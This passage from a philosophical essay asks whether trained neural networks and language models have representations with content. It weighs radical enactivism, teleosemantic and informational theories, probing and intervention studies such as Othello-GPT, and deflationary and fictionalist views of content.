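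His tools are dynamical equations and ecological psychology, which James Gibson founded. Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal already contains the information it needs, so the animal has only to detect it and doesn't have to reconstruct the scene. The psychologist David Lee worked out a neat case in the 1970s. Suppose an object of width s is a distance d away and approaching at a constant speed v. It takes up a visual angle of roughly φ = s/d, and this angle grows at the rate φ′ = sv/d². Dividing one by the other gives

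φ/φ′ = d/v

which is the time until the object arrives. A board one metre wide, 20 metres away and approaching at 10 metres a second takes up 0.05 radians, and the angle is growing by 0.025 radians a second. The figures are the same for a car two metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second. An observer with nothing else to go on couldn't tell the board from the car but would know that either will arrive in two seconds, which is what matters for getting out of the way.

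A network that has learned to brake a vehicle would allow a fairly sharp test of the ecological explanation. An ecological psychologist should expect to find something in the network that tracks φ/φ′, and no separate estimates of distance and speed that the network then divides. If interventions showed that the network does estimate distance and speed separately and combine them, the ecological explanation would be wrong for that network. Finding a state that tracks φ/φ′ wouldn't quite show that the network does without representations, because Bechtel would call that state a representation of time to arrival.

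Chemero's question about explanation is harder to answer for an engine than for a large network. The governor's equation fits on one line, and anyone who can solve it learns little more from being told that the arms represent speed. Researchers also have complete equations for a language model, since they know every weight and operation, but with billions of weights the equations don't help anyone see why the model wrote "are". Saying that a certain direction tracks plural subjects is much shorter, and researchers can use it to predict what will happen if they change that direction. Chemero could reply that there may also be a short dynamical description of the paths that activations tend to follow. He would have a strong case if such descriptions predicted the effects of new interventions as well as talk of representations does. If they regularly did worse, or worked only when researchers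 labelled the paths with what they were about, the epistemological thesis would be hard to defend.

### Habits instead of symbols

Unlike these thinkers, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) write about current networks in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*. They object to the common description of deep learning in which a network's early layers extract representations of features and its later layers reason with them. In their view, this description comes from an older philosophy that treats the mind as a machine for manipulating symbols, and nothing technical requires it.

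Their alternative draws on phenomenology, especially the work of Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He thought that past experiences settle like sediment into habits rather than being stored one by one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied this to navigation, arguing that someone who knows a city doesn't need an inner map because what they have learned has changed how the city looks to them. Beckmann and colleagues see something similar in neural network training, where each example shifts the weights a little and all the weights then help process the next input.

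One of Beckmann and colleagues' examples is an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, in which a person looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly seems upright. Merleau-Ponty held that objects, and faces in particular, act as anchors for this adjustment. RotNet, a network that engineers trained to classify pictures as turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, also responds most strongly to regions containing faces and objects. Beckmann and colleagues add that a network trained only on upright faces would fail on inverted ones. They reason that if it had translated the faces into symbols, it could have undone the rotation. That doesn't follow, because a representation can be useful only under the conditions in which a system acquired it, just as a street map of Paris is useful only in Paris.

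Beckmann and colleagues also object to calling embeddings representations. Embeddings are activations that engineers take from one network and reuse for another task. Engineers call them representations, and their successful reuse might seem to justify the word. Beckmann and colleagues argue that an embedding belongs to a single input and not to a general property, that many different inputs can produce the same embedding, and that it represents something only for the engineer who chose to use it. The first objection doesn't apply to linear features, since researchers fit a direction across many inputs. The second sets too high a standard for representation, because nobody could reconstruct the tree from the word "forty" on a card. The third is stronger, but the network's later layers respond to a direction whether or not an engineer is looking at it, so intervening on the direction partly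 answers the objection.

Their main prediction is that nobody will be able to break a network down into operations on symbols. More precisely, they deny that every variable, relation and parameter in a network stands for some element of what it models. A network could fall well short of that standard and still contain hundreds of directions that track nameable properties. When a region plays a specific role in the network's processing, they call its activity a "re-presentation", meaning that it shows an earlier experience again without standing for an external thing. Their view is therefore compatible with a single feature that passes a probe and an intervention. A full account of how a network performs some task would contradict their view, at least for that task, if it named the quantities and steps involved and correctly predicted what happens when researchers alter any of them. They say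 that the comparison with human experience has limits, because networks lack a body that constantly adjusts itself and, where language is concerned, a life shared with other speakers.

### Intelligence without a test for content

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, criticises researchers at Microsoft for judging the intelligence of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by its answers alone. He argues that they needed to look inside the model. His argument draws on a view that goes back to Dretske, that a system is intelligent only if it has representations with content and their content helps to cause what it does.

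*Beyond Representation*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Synthese*, rejects both conditions. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, makes much the same case in more detail. It answers the first condition by arguing that there is no settled scientific account of mental representation, while psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers already have definitions of intelligence that don't depend on one. It answers the second by arguing that a representation has its effects through its vehicle, so if intelligence required content itself to be a cause, people wouldn't be intelligent either. The abstract applies this argument even to states inside a language model whose structure resembles what they are supposedly about, and it holds that researchers label probed states as they do because the labels are useful.

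The argument about causes is probably too quick. Dretske answered that what a state indicates can explain why learning connected it to a certain behaviour, even if only the state's physical properties trigger that behaviour on a given occasion. Similarly, one could say that training connected a direction to plural verbs because the direction covaried with plural subjects. This makes covariance part of the explanation, but whether content is also part of it remains the point in dispute with Hutto and Myin.

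The abstract proposes judging intelligence by success in behaviour, the complexity of the mechanism and the conditions under which the system learned, rather than by content. It rates language models below people on the last two, partly because they need far more examples than a child does. It makes no prediction about whether probes will find maps or board positions in a network, and it allows that representation may be a useful idea for explaining what AI systems do. A discovery inside a network could still count indirectly against the proposal. Suppose two models did equally well on every available test, had equally complex mechanisms and had learned from the same data. Suppose also that researchers could predict which of them would fail on a new kind of problem only by describing what their internal states represented. The proposed criteria would then have missed a difference in ability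 that the representational description revealed.

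## The case that neural networks have representations

Philosophers who argue that neural networks have representations usually start with a theory of content developed for animals and people and check whether a trained network meets the theory's conditions. Their case therefore depends on both the theory they choose and what researchers find inside the network.

### Theories made for animals and people

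Informational theories build content out of covariance. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a strict version from Dretske's early work, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and the right background conditions, it is certain to be so. Other theorists require only that the state make it more likely, and some measure the link as mutual information:

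I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at finding out its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose half the sentences in a sample have plural subjects. Whether a subject is plural is then as uncertain as a fair coin flip, so the entropy is 1 bit. Now suppose a direction in a network's activations indicates the right answer nine times out of ten, for singular and plural subjects alike. The remaining surprise is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the direction carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about number.

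Teleosemantic theories add a function, and most take their account of functions from biology. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait still exists. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this theory to V1, an early visual area of the brain, much as Miłkowski applied Dretske's account to hallucination. Natural selection kept certain neurons there because they responded to edges, so if an illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they wrongly represent one.

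Structural theories of representation rely on similarities in structure, but these are easy to find, and several unrelated domains can share one structure. Structural theorists therefore usually also require that the system use or acquire the similarity in a certain way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models, too, need more than structural similarity to represent the real world.

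The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines these ideas. On his account, representations are internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, either correlations or structural correspondences. They interact in internal processes, or algorithms, that serve some task. A system's task can come from natural selection or from learning, and Landau and Keren note that Shea therefore drops many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier teleosemantics. This makes his theory much easier to apply to neural networks, which have no evolutionary history.

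Shea also answers Hutto and Myin's complaint that content explains nothing in a basic mind. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles, and a description of its neurons and muscles would be different each time. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, a single explanation covers all the cases, and an incorrect representation can explain why the squirrel goes to the wrong place when it does. Hutto and Myin could reply, as Myin did about the young bird's song, that structural correspondence already explains the success, and that calling the correspondence "correct" only repeats that it holds.

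### A map of Toronto

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions that researchers can test. A state R inside a system S represents a feature z if it meets four of them:

- Information: R carries information about z, so their mutual information is above zero.
- Exploitability: S is able to use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
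- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman considers these conditions jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. He illustrates them with his map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and he can use it to get from any point in the city to any other. If he could only use it to soak up spilled milk, the information wouldn't be exploitable. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but nothing he does relates to the ink supply, so the map doesn't represent it.

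The main rival explanation Yetman considers is that a network works as a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, so a network that only looked things up should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yetman cites two experiments in which networks did not fail. In one, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, 99.98% of the network's moves in ordinary games were still legal, against 99.99% for the network trained on everything.

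In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed the language model GPT-3 sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that each colour had a new code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, which would be hard to achieve by remembering pairs from its training text.

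Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can show whether a network has representations. He imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to work. So he turns to experiments that probe a network's activations and intervene on them. Researchers have read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations and then altered an activation so that a disc changed sides. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT's states meet all four conditions.

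Watt's governor seems to meet the four conditions too, since its arms would pass probing and intervention tests and keep the engine steady under many loads. Yetman may not welcome this, since he cites van Gelder when he describes feedback loops as a way for organisms to manage without inner proxies. Hutto and Myin could grant that networks meet all four conditions, because none of them concerns truth or accuracy. Yetman says he gives no account of what determines the content of a model's states.

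### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

An earlier proposal, Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), does require that error be possible. It sets three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property of a model's input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property for some input.

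Harding also explains how to test such claims. She recommends using the smallest probes that succeed, since a large probe might compute something that the network doesn't. She adds a control for interventions, because one activation can carry information about several properties. Suppose researchers erase information about grammatical number from an activation, and the model then makes errors in verb agreement. If a probe for tense still works afterwards, they have some reason to attribute the errors to the loss of number. If that probe fails, the intervention may have damaged the information about tense too.

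Yetman agrees with much of this but objects to tying representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain all his journeys, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman thinks neither does so alone. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost.

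Yetman is right that an accurate map doesn't guarantee success. But his own example depends on the map being wrong about the side streets, so the map can misrepresent, which is all Harding's criterion requires. To apply the criterion to a network, though, researchers still need a theory of content to supply the standard of correctness, as Millière and Buckner point out.

### Five conditions on having a mind

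Goldstein and Levinstein are more explicit about truth. They hypothesize that a language model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. They collect conditions from several theories of content, without defending any one theory, and argue that language models meet each condition.

| Condition | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite |
|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes read the squares of the board from Othello-GPT with an error rate of 1.7% |
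| States help to cause what the system does | Editing those activations changes the moves that the network predicts |
| States interact as they do in ordinary reasoning | Networks build general models of a domain and apply them to new cases |
| The structure of the states mirrors what they represent | Relations among colour words in text-only models partly match the similarities people see among colours |
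| The states came about through selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce the loss |

Because they cover so many theories, they needn't decide which is right. But their evidence comes from several different networks, and a theory that sets several conditions requires a single state to meet them all. Some of the evidence is also only behavioural. In one study they cite, GPT-4 judged whether a makeshift object counted as a mop, and it weighed the object's shape and its maker's purpose much as people do. This is suggestive, but the researchers who ran the study were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had an inner causal model of mops.

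Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that some findings count against their view. Other researchers think Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules, and language models that learn "A is B" can fail on "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of the five conditions to a degree, but reply that language models meet them to a higher degree. That reply is reasonable if representation comes in degrees, but it is less helpful against Hutto and Myin, who don't think that meeting the same conditions more fully would give a system states that can be true or false.

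### From text to uranium

A language model trained only on text raises a further problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks, which work with vectors, the vector grounding problem.

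They argue that a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Text carries information about the world because people who deal with the world write it, and a model can pick up that information indirectly. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

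The condition about function is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from the ultimate functions that a model may serve by predicting text, such as describing things accurately. Their main argument concerns the further training that companies give chatbots. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model.

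If evaluators prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because they want accurate answers, training strengthens whatever internal states helped produce "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states persist because they carry information about Australia, and so acquire the function of carrying it. Visual input isn't enough by itself to give a network's states this function. A network that learns to match pictures with captions may still represent only patterns in pixels and words, unless its training also selects for accuracy about the world.

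The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a system has meaningful states, when most of a chatbot's abilities come from its earlier training on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate, since quite simple animals have meaningful states. They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to give a system such states. In a board game, the legal moves depend on the position, so a network that learns to predict moves may come to have states with the function of tracking the position.

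### Does training select for anything but text?

Both arguments require training to be a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein say that it is, because weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that help an animal reproduce do. Mutations are random and the steps of gradient descent are not, but they don't think this matters, since both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal functioning. Natural selection also acts on a population of rivals, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. But animals don't need a population of rivals to learn either, so anyone who accepts that learning can create functions, as Shea does, can hardly exclude networks on this ground.

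A more serious objection is that training selects only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict it. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from states that track physical quantities. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but eyes still have the function of seeing.

Research on small networks shows that a training objective can leave a network many ways to meet it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new ones too, and the researchers found that it was now placing numbers on a circle and adding them by moving around it. This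 shows that training can produce an elegant method, but not that the network's states have the function of representing numbers.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the objection from within teleosemantics. It argues that a model trained only to predict text represents statistics about which words occur together, and that further training shifts its states towards representing what people believe. Evaluators can reward only what they think is accurate. If most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same training would make the model more likely to give "Sydney" as the answer.

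The problem of the frog arises again here, because in most training examples the accurate answer is also the one that evaluators accept, so selection favours states that track either. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that evaluators are asked to reward accuracy, so rewarding a false answer is a mistake in the training. But this reply takes its standard from the evaluators' instructions, and it is unclear why that standard should apply to the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. That would be a better answer if they claimed only that talk of content is useful. But they claim that the content is there whether or not anyone interprets it, so something other than our convenience must determine what it is.

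### What no probe could detect

On theories that rely on history, physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact physical copy of a man. The copy has no evolutionary or personal past, so on traditional teleosemantic theories its brain states have no content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, similarly, if a network's randomly set weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would represent nothing, although even brief further training could begin to change that.

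The two networks would produce the same activations for every input, so every probe and intervention would give the same result on both. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, then, no experiment on a network's activations can by itself establish that they have content. Researchers also need to know the network's history and have a reason to think that this kind of history creates correctness conditions.

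The hard problem of content bears on networks here because Hutto and Myin deny that any history of selection can give a state content without public practices. On their view, a direction that fails to perform the function it acquired in training isn't false, just as a heart that stops isn't false. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the milder difficulty that teleosemantics assumes a system that already uses its states in an organised way. Interventions can help with this difficulty by showing which later layers respond to a state and how, but they can't show that the response makes the state true or false.

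In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they deliberately relied on mainstream theories made for biological systems, and that the best theory for networks may be quite different. A model's states might even have contents that match no human concept. They expect any good theory to separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles and help predict the effects of interventions. Hutto and Myin would presumably deny that a network trained to predict text makes the kind of error such a theory is meant to explain.

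## Two uses of the word representation, and the deflationary view

When an interpretability researcher reports finding representations in a network and a radical enactivist denies that it has any, they may not be contradicting each other. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that research on representation developed independently in machine learning, philosophy and neuroscience. Engineers mostly wanted a word for the useful ways a network recodes its input, while philosophers wanted to know how anything in a head could be about the world.

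### From distributed representations to representation learning

In the 1980s, neural network researchers spoke of a "distributed representation" when a network encoded an item as a pattern across many neurons, instead of giving each item its own neuron. In 1986, "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised backpropagation, an efficient way of doing the calculations that gradient descent requires. One network in the paper learned the relationships within an English family and an Italian one. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input didn't show anyone's nationality or generation. After training, one neuron deeper in the network mostly tracked nationality and another tracked generation. The network had learned a representation in the sense that it had learned to recode its input in a way that helped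 with the task.

By 2015 this usage had become a definition of the field. Landau and Keren quote an influential paper from that year, which describes deep-learning methods as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest version of the idea, in which any non-constant function of some data represents the data. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

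This is less careless than it sounds. Let X be the pixels of a photograph, Y whether it shows a cat, and Z the activation of a later layer, which the network computes from the pixels alone. Information theory guarantees that

I(Y,Z) ≤ I(Y,X)

so the later layer can't contain more information about the cat than the pixels did. But a simple linear probe may be able to read "cat" from the later layer and not from the pixels. Engineers say that the later layer has a better representation, meaning that the information is easier to use. Ideally, an encoding would keep everything the task needs and nothing else. One that falls short of this is a poor representation, but it isn't a false one.

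Baker and colleagues use prism glasses to show that the loose usage leaves out misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image entering their eyes will at first reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents the object's position. But their visual states carry just as much information about that position as before, so we can't describe the mistake in terms of information alone.

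Many researchers use the word more strictly. Some require a state to carry information that matters for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, which is roughly what a linear probe tests. Others also require that the system actually use the information, which they test by intervening. Baker and colleagues think this strictest usage allows for misrepresentation. For example, when a hand closes on empty air, some internal state may have had an effect that would have been appropriate if an object had been there. But to say what the state was wrong about, researchers need a hypothesis about the system's goals, so the problem of the frog and the fly remains unsolved.

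### Where the argument slides

These differences make it easy to argue from what engineers have found to a conclusion about content:

1. Trained neural networks learn representations.
2. Representations have content, so they can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.
3. So trained neural networks have states that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.
4. These networks take no part in public practices of making and correcting claims.
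5. So content doesn't depend on such practices, and radical enactivism is false.

The argument fails at step 3. If "representation" means a useful encoding, the first premise is true, but nobody has shown that useful encodings can be true or false. If it means a state with content, the second premise is true, but the first is the claim in dispute. The argument needs the extra premise that the encodings networks learn and use have correctness conditions. Shea, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and others try to justify that premise, and Hutto and Myin reject it. Someone convinced that networks have no content also can't conclude from this that the probes and interventions were faulty.

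The two senses are related. Williams and colleagues suggest that engineers call activations representations because they presume that activations encode information for the network to use. That makes a slide from one sense to the other hard to notice. Landau and Keren find this slide in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured, within each of two models, how similar the activations were for every pair of inputs in a set, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in both models. The match was closer for larger and better models, even when one processed images and the other text. Huh and colleagues suggested that such models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

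Landau and Keren object that the measurements concern representations in the engineers' sense, while the conclusion requires representations that are about reality. Two models could arrange their inputs the same way without either arrangement being accurate about anything. The evidence has also weakened. Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that chance correlations multiply as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

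"Feature" is used both for a direction and for a property of the input, which encourages a similar slip. Suppose someone reports that a "curve feature" is active on a picture that contains no curves. If the feature is a direction, the claim means only that the direction is active. If the feature is the property of being curved, the claim makes no sense, since the picture doesn't have that property. The claim describes an error only if the direction has curves as its content. Williams and colleagues recommend asking separately which contents a model has learned to represent and which parts of the model are the vehicles. An autoencoder that finds ten narrow features instead of one broad one has produced more candidate vehicles, but this doesn't settle whether the model represents ten things.

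Some philosophers conclude that AI needs its own concept of representation. In *Intro to the Symposium*, their overview of a 2026 special issue, Sprevak and Fallon report that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster see fundamental differences between the concepts used in AI and cognitive science, including over content and the ability to misrepresent. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, considers building a new theory for networks but warns that it might fall outside the methods of cognitive science. Such a theory would also weaken the case against Hutto and Myin, because finding a new kind of state in networks would tell us little about whether frogs have representations in the original sense.

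### Ramsey's job description challenge

In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey distinguished two questions that theories of content often conflate, namely what makes a state function as a representation at all and what gives it its particular content. He called answering the first the job description challenge. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that an answer must say, in causal or computational terms, how the system's use of the state makes the state's content relevant. The answer must also fit reasonably well with what people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, and it mustn't make representations so common that the claim to have found one is trivial.

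Ramsey's main example of a failed answer is the receptor, a state that something in the environment reliably activates. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. Ward calls the counterpart on the output side a trigger. When a motor neuron in the spine fires, the muscle tends to contract, but the neuron is not representing the command "contract". These examples cast doubt on the usual tests for representation in networks. A probe can show that a direction behaves like a receptor, and an intervention can show that it behaves like a trigger. A direction that passes both tests might still be only a relay switch, which is what Ramsey thinks receptors are.

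Ward proposes that a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours as conditions change. By that standard, a direction that only ever made "are" more likely would be a trigger, while one that kept verbs and pronouns in agreement, whatever words a sentence required, would have a better claim to being a representation.

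Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, complains that researchers now call almost anything a representation if input activates it and it plays some part in the processing. He says the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he calls vacuous. His example is the neurons and weights of neural networks. He suspects that researchers call these representations partly because many people define cognition as involving representations, so a model without any wouldn't count as a model of cognition. Ramsey rejects that definition, and therefore doesn't think a network without representations would be any less relevant to psychology. He does accept that symbols in traditional AI programs can represent, by modelling some part of the world.

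Yetman agrees with the complaint and offers his four conditions as a stricter definition. Rupert (2018) points out that Hutto and Myin make a related charge, that the states in naturalistic theories don't do what they do by functioning as representations. According to Ward, Rupert answers Ramsey by saying that a scientific concept needn't match the ordinary one. That seems right, since physicists use "work" in a special sense. But engineers who give this answer can no longer assume that their representations are true or false in the way that claims and maps are.

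According to Sprevak and Fallon, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have since pressed this point, arguing that neuroscientists can explain and predict just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator" as by calling it a representation. Ramsey and Krakauer want stronger evidence before calling a state a representation, such as evidence about how higher-level computations use it.

### What researchers say when asked

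Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word. Of the 736 people who completed their survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces. On a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they then rated six descriptions of the response: that the brain was representing the stimulus, identifying it, carrying information about it, processing it or responding to it, and that the brain's activity was about it.

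A large majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular response to faces, their average answer on "representing" was "neither agree nor disagree". The average didn't conceal two opposed camps, because the answers clustered around the middle. They were more willing to say that the brain was responding, processing or carrying information. Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions:

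| What participants read | What neuroscientists and psychologists said |
|---|---|
| The response came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | It made little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no clear effect |
| The area was part of a larger network for recognising faces, or the description didn't mention one | It had no detectable effect on "represents" |
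| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | On average, they declined to call this a misrepresentation |

The last result is the most relevant to radical enactivism. Philosophers generally hold that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and Favela and Machery infer that the scientists' concept may not distinguish representations from natural signs like tree rings. They suggest reforming the concept or eliminating it. In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they add a third option, keeping the concept even though it is imprecise, as biologists do with "gene".

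Richmond (2023), in a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, thinks the survey's design doesn't suit its conclusion. Scientists who can't tell from a short description whether some activity is a representation may not be confused about what representations are. "Neither agree nor disagree" is a sensible answer to a question that leaves out relevant facts, and one stray response to a house is weak evidence of error. Still, when Favela and Machery gave one such fact, that the area belonged to a larger network, it didn't help. The survey shows that many scientists use the word "representation" without a settled test for it, but it isn't evidence of what machine-learning researchers mean by the word, since they weren't among the groups Favela and Machery analysed.

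In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the loose usage. They argue that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so scientists have good reason not to rule any out in advance. This is a fair defence of a working vocabulary, but it also means that finding a "representation" in the loose sense can't settle whether anything has content.

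### Content as a gloss

Perhaps scientists can keep talking about representations without supposing that content is a further fact about the states they study. Egan defends this position with three claims in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. Treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Theorists always attribute content for some practical purpose, as an informal commentary, or gloss, on an account that doesn't itself need content.

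Egan's view works well for a network that does arithmetic, like the one Nanda and colleagues found adding numbers on a circle. Suppose a similar network adds hours on a twelve-hour clock, with 30 degrees for each hour. To add 9 and 5, it adds 270 and 150 degrees to get 420, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. To explain the network, we map its activations onto numbers and show that its physical changes follow the sum. Egan calls these numbers the mathematical contents of the states, but she sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent them. The mapping is justified because it captures how the network's states cause one another.

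This explanation does not require the numbers to be hours. The twelve notes of the musical scale also wrap around. If we count up from C as 0, A is 9, and going up five steps gives 14, which wraps around to 2, the note D. The same network, with the same weights, could transpose music. Whether we say that its 2 stands for two o'clock or for D depends on what we use the network for. An engineer who has connected it to a clock can say that it got the time wrong, which is a useful way to sort its successes from its failures. On Egan's view, explaining why it succeeds requires only the computation and the normal correlations between the network's states and its surroundings.

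She treats the frog similarly. A biologist interested in the frog's place in its environment may say that its state means "fly", one interested in its survival may say "food", and one studying the mechanism may say "small dark moving thing". These biologists need not be competing to discover the state's true content.

Orlandi (2026), reviewing the book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from such cases unpersuasive, because our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. Orlandi also asks why a mapping onto numbers should count as content at all, and why it succeeds. A realist would say that it succeeds because the system really computes with contentful states. This answer seems unnecessary for the clock network, since the way its states cause one another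 already explains why the mapping works. For a toad that evolved to catch prey, the realist can at least appeal to a history that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but that appeal relies on the disputed claim that biological function creates standards of truth.

A reader of Egan's post objected that theorists can't first describe a neutral mechanism and add the gloss later, because they pick out a "prey-catching mechanism" by already interpreting what the animal does. Similarly, researchers find a direction for plural subjects in a language model only after sorting sentences into singular and plural. Egan replied that theorists may use content to describe what they want to explain without using it in the explanation. This is a good reply, but it makes her view depend more on the vehicles, which she takes to be real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her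 realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". Neural networks give this worry some support, because if the directions an autoencoder finds depend on the experimenter's settings, the choice of vehicle may be partly practical too.

### Useful without being true

Fictionalists go further than Egan. As Orlandi explains, they treat talk of mental representation as a convenient fiction, like describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. A student can learn from the comparison without believing that an electron has a surface. Similarly, a researcher might say that a direction "tells" later layers that the subject is plural, and use that claim to predict which verb the model will produce after an intervention. On the fictionalist view, the claim is literally false, but the prediction can still be right.

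A fictionalist can answer the objection that a fiction shouldn't predict experiments so well, because a useful fiction has to fit the facts. If the researcher said instead that the direction was about the weather, the predictions would fail, because the direction doesn't covary with the weather and doesn't affect what the model writes about it. The fictionalist can therefore explain the successful predictions by the direction's covariance and causal role, which is almost exactly how Myin explained the young bird's song. Egan doesn't need to call the attribution false. She compares content to the numbers on a temperature scale. It is true that a cup of water is at 20°C, even though there is no number inside the water.

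Both positions concede to Hutto and Myin that no activation is true or false apart from the way people interpret it. If content is a gloss or a fiction, probes and interventions can't show otherwise. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, argues that a deflationary account dissolves the hard problem of content and lets enactivists accept representations in scientific models. The problem does disappear for the internal states of networks and frogs, since nobody has to explain how covariance becomes content if it never does. But the deflationary account gives up the claim that Hutto and Myin were attacking. The two sides still disagree about whether talk of content is worth keeping, and the deflationist has the stronger case wherever such talk helps researchers predict what a network will do.

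Baker and colleagues also play down the question of what really counts as a representation, because many different notions serve different kinds of research. They accept that we can still ask whether a system has the structure a theory ascribes to it. They add that a notion meant to distinguish minds from other systems would need more than information, a usable format and actual use. Hutto and Myin are asking about that more demanding notion, so accepting several looser ones doesn't answer them.

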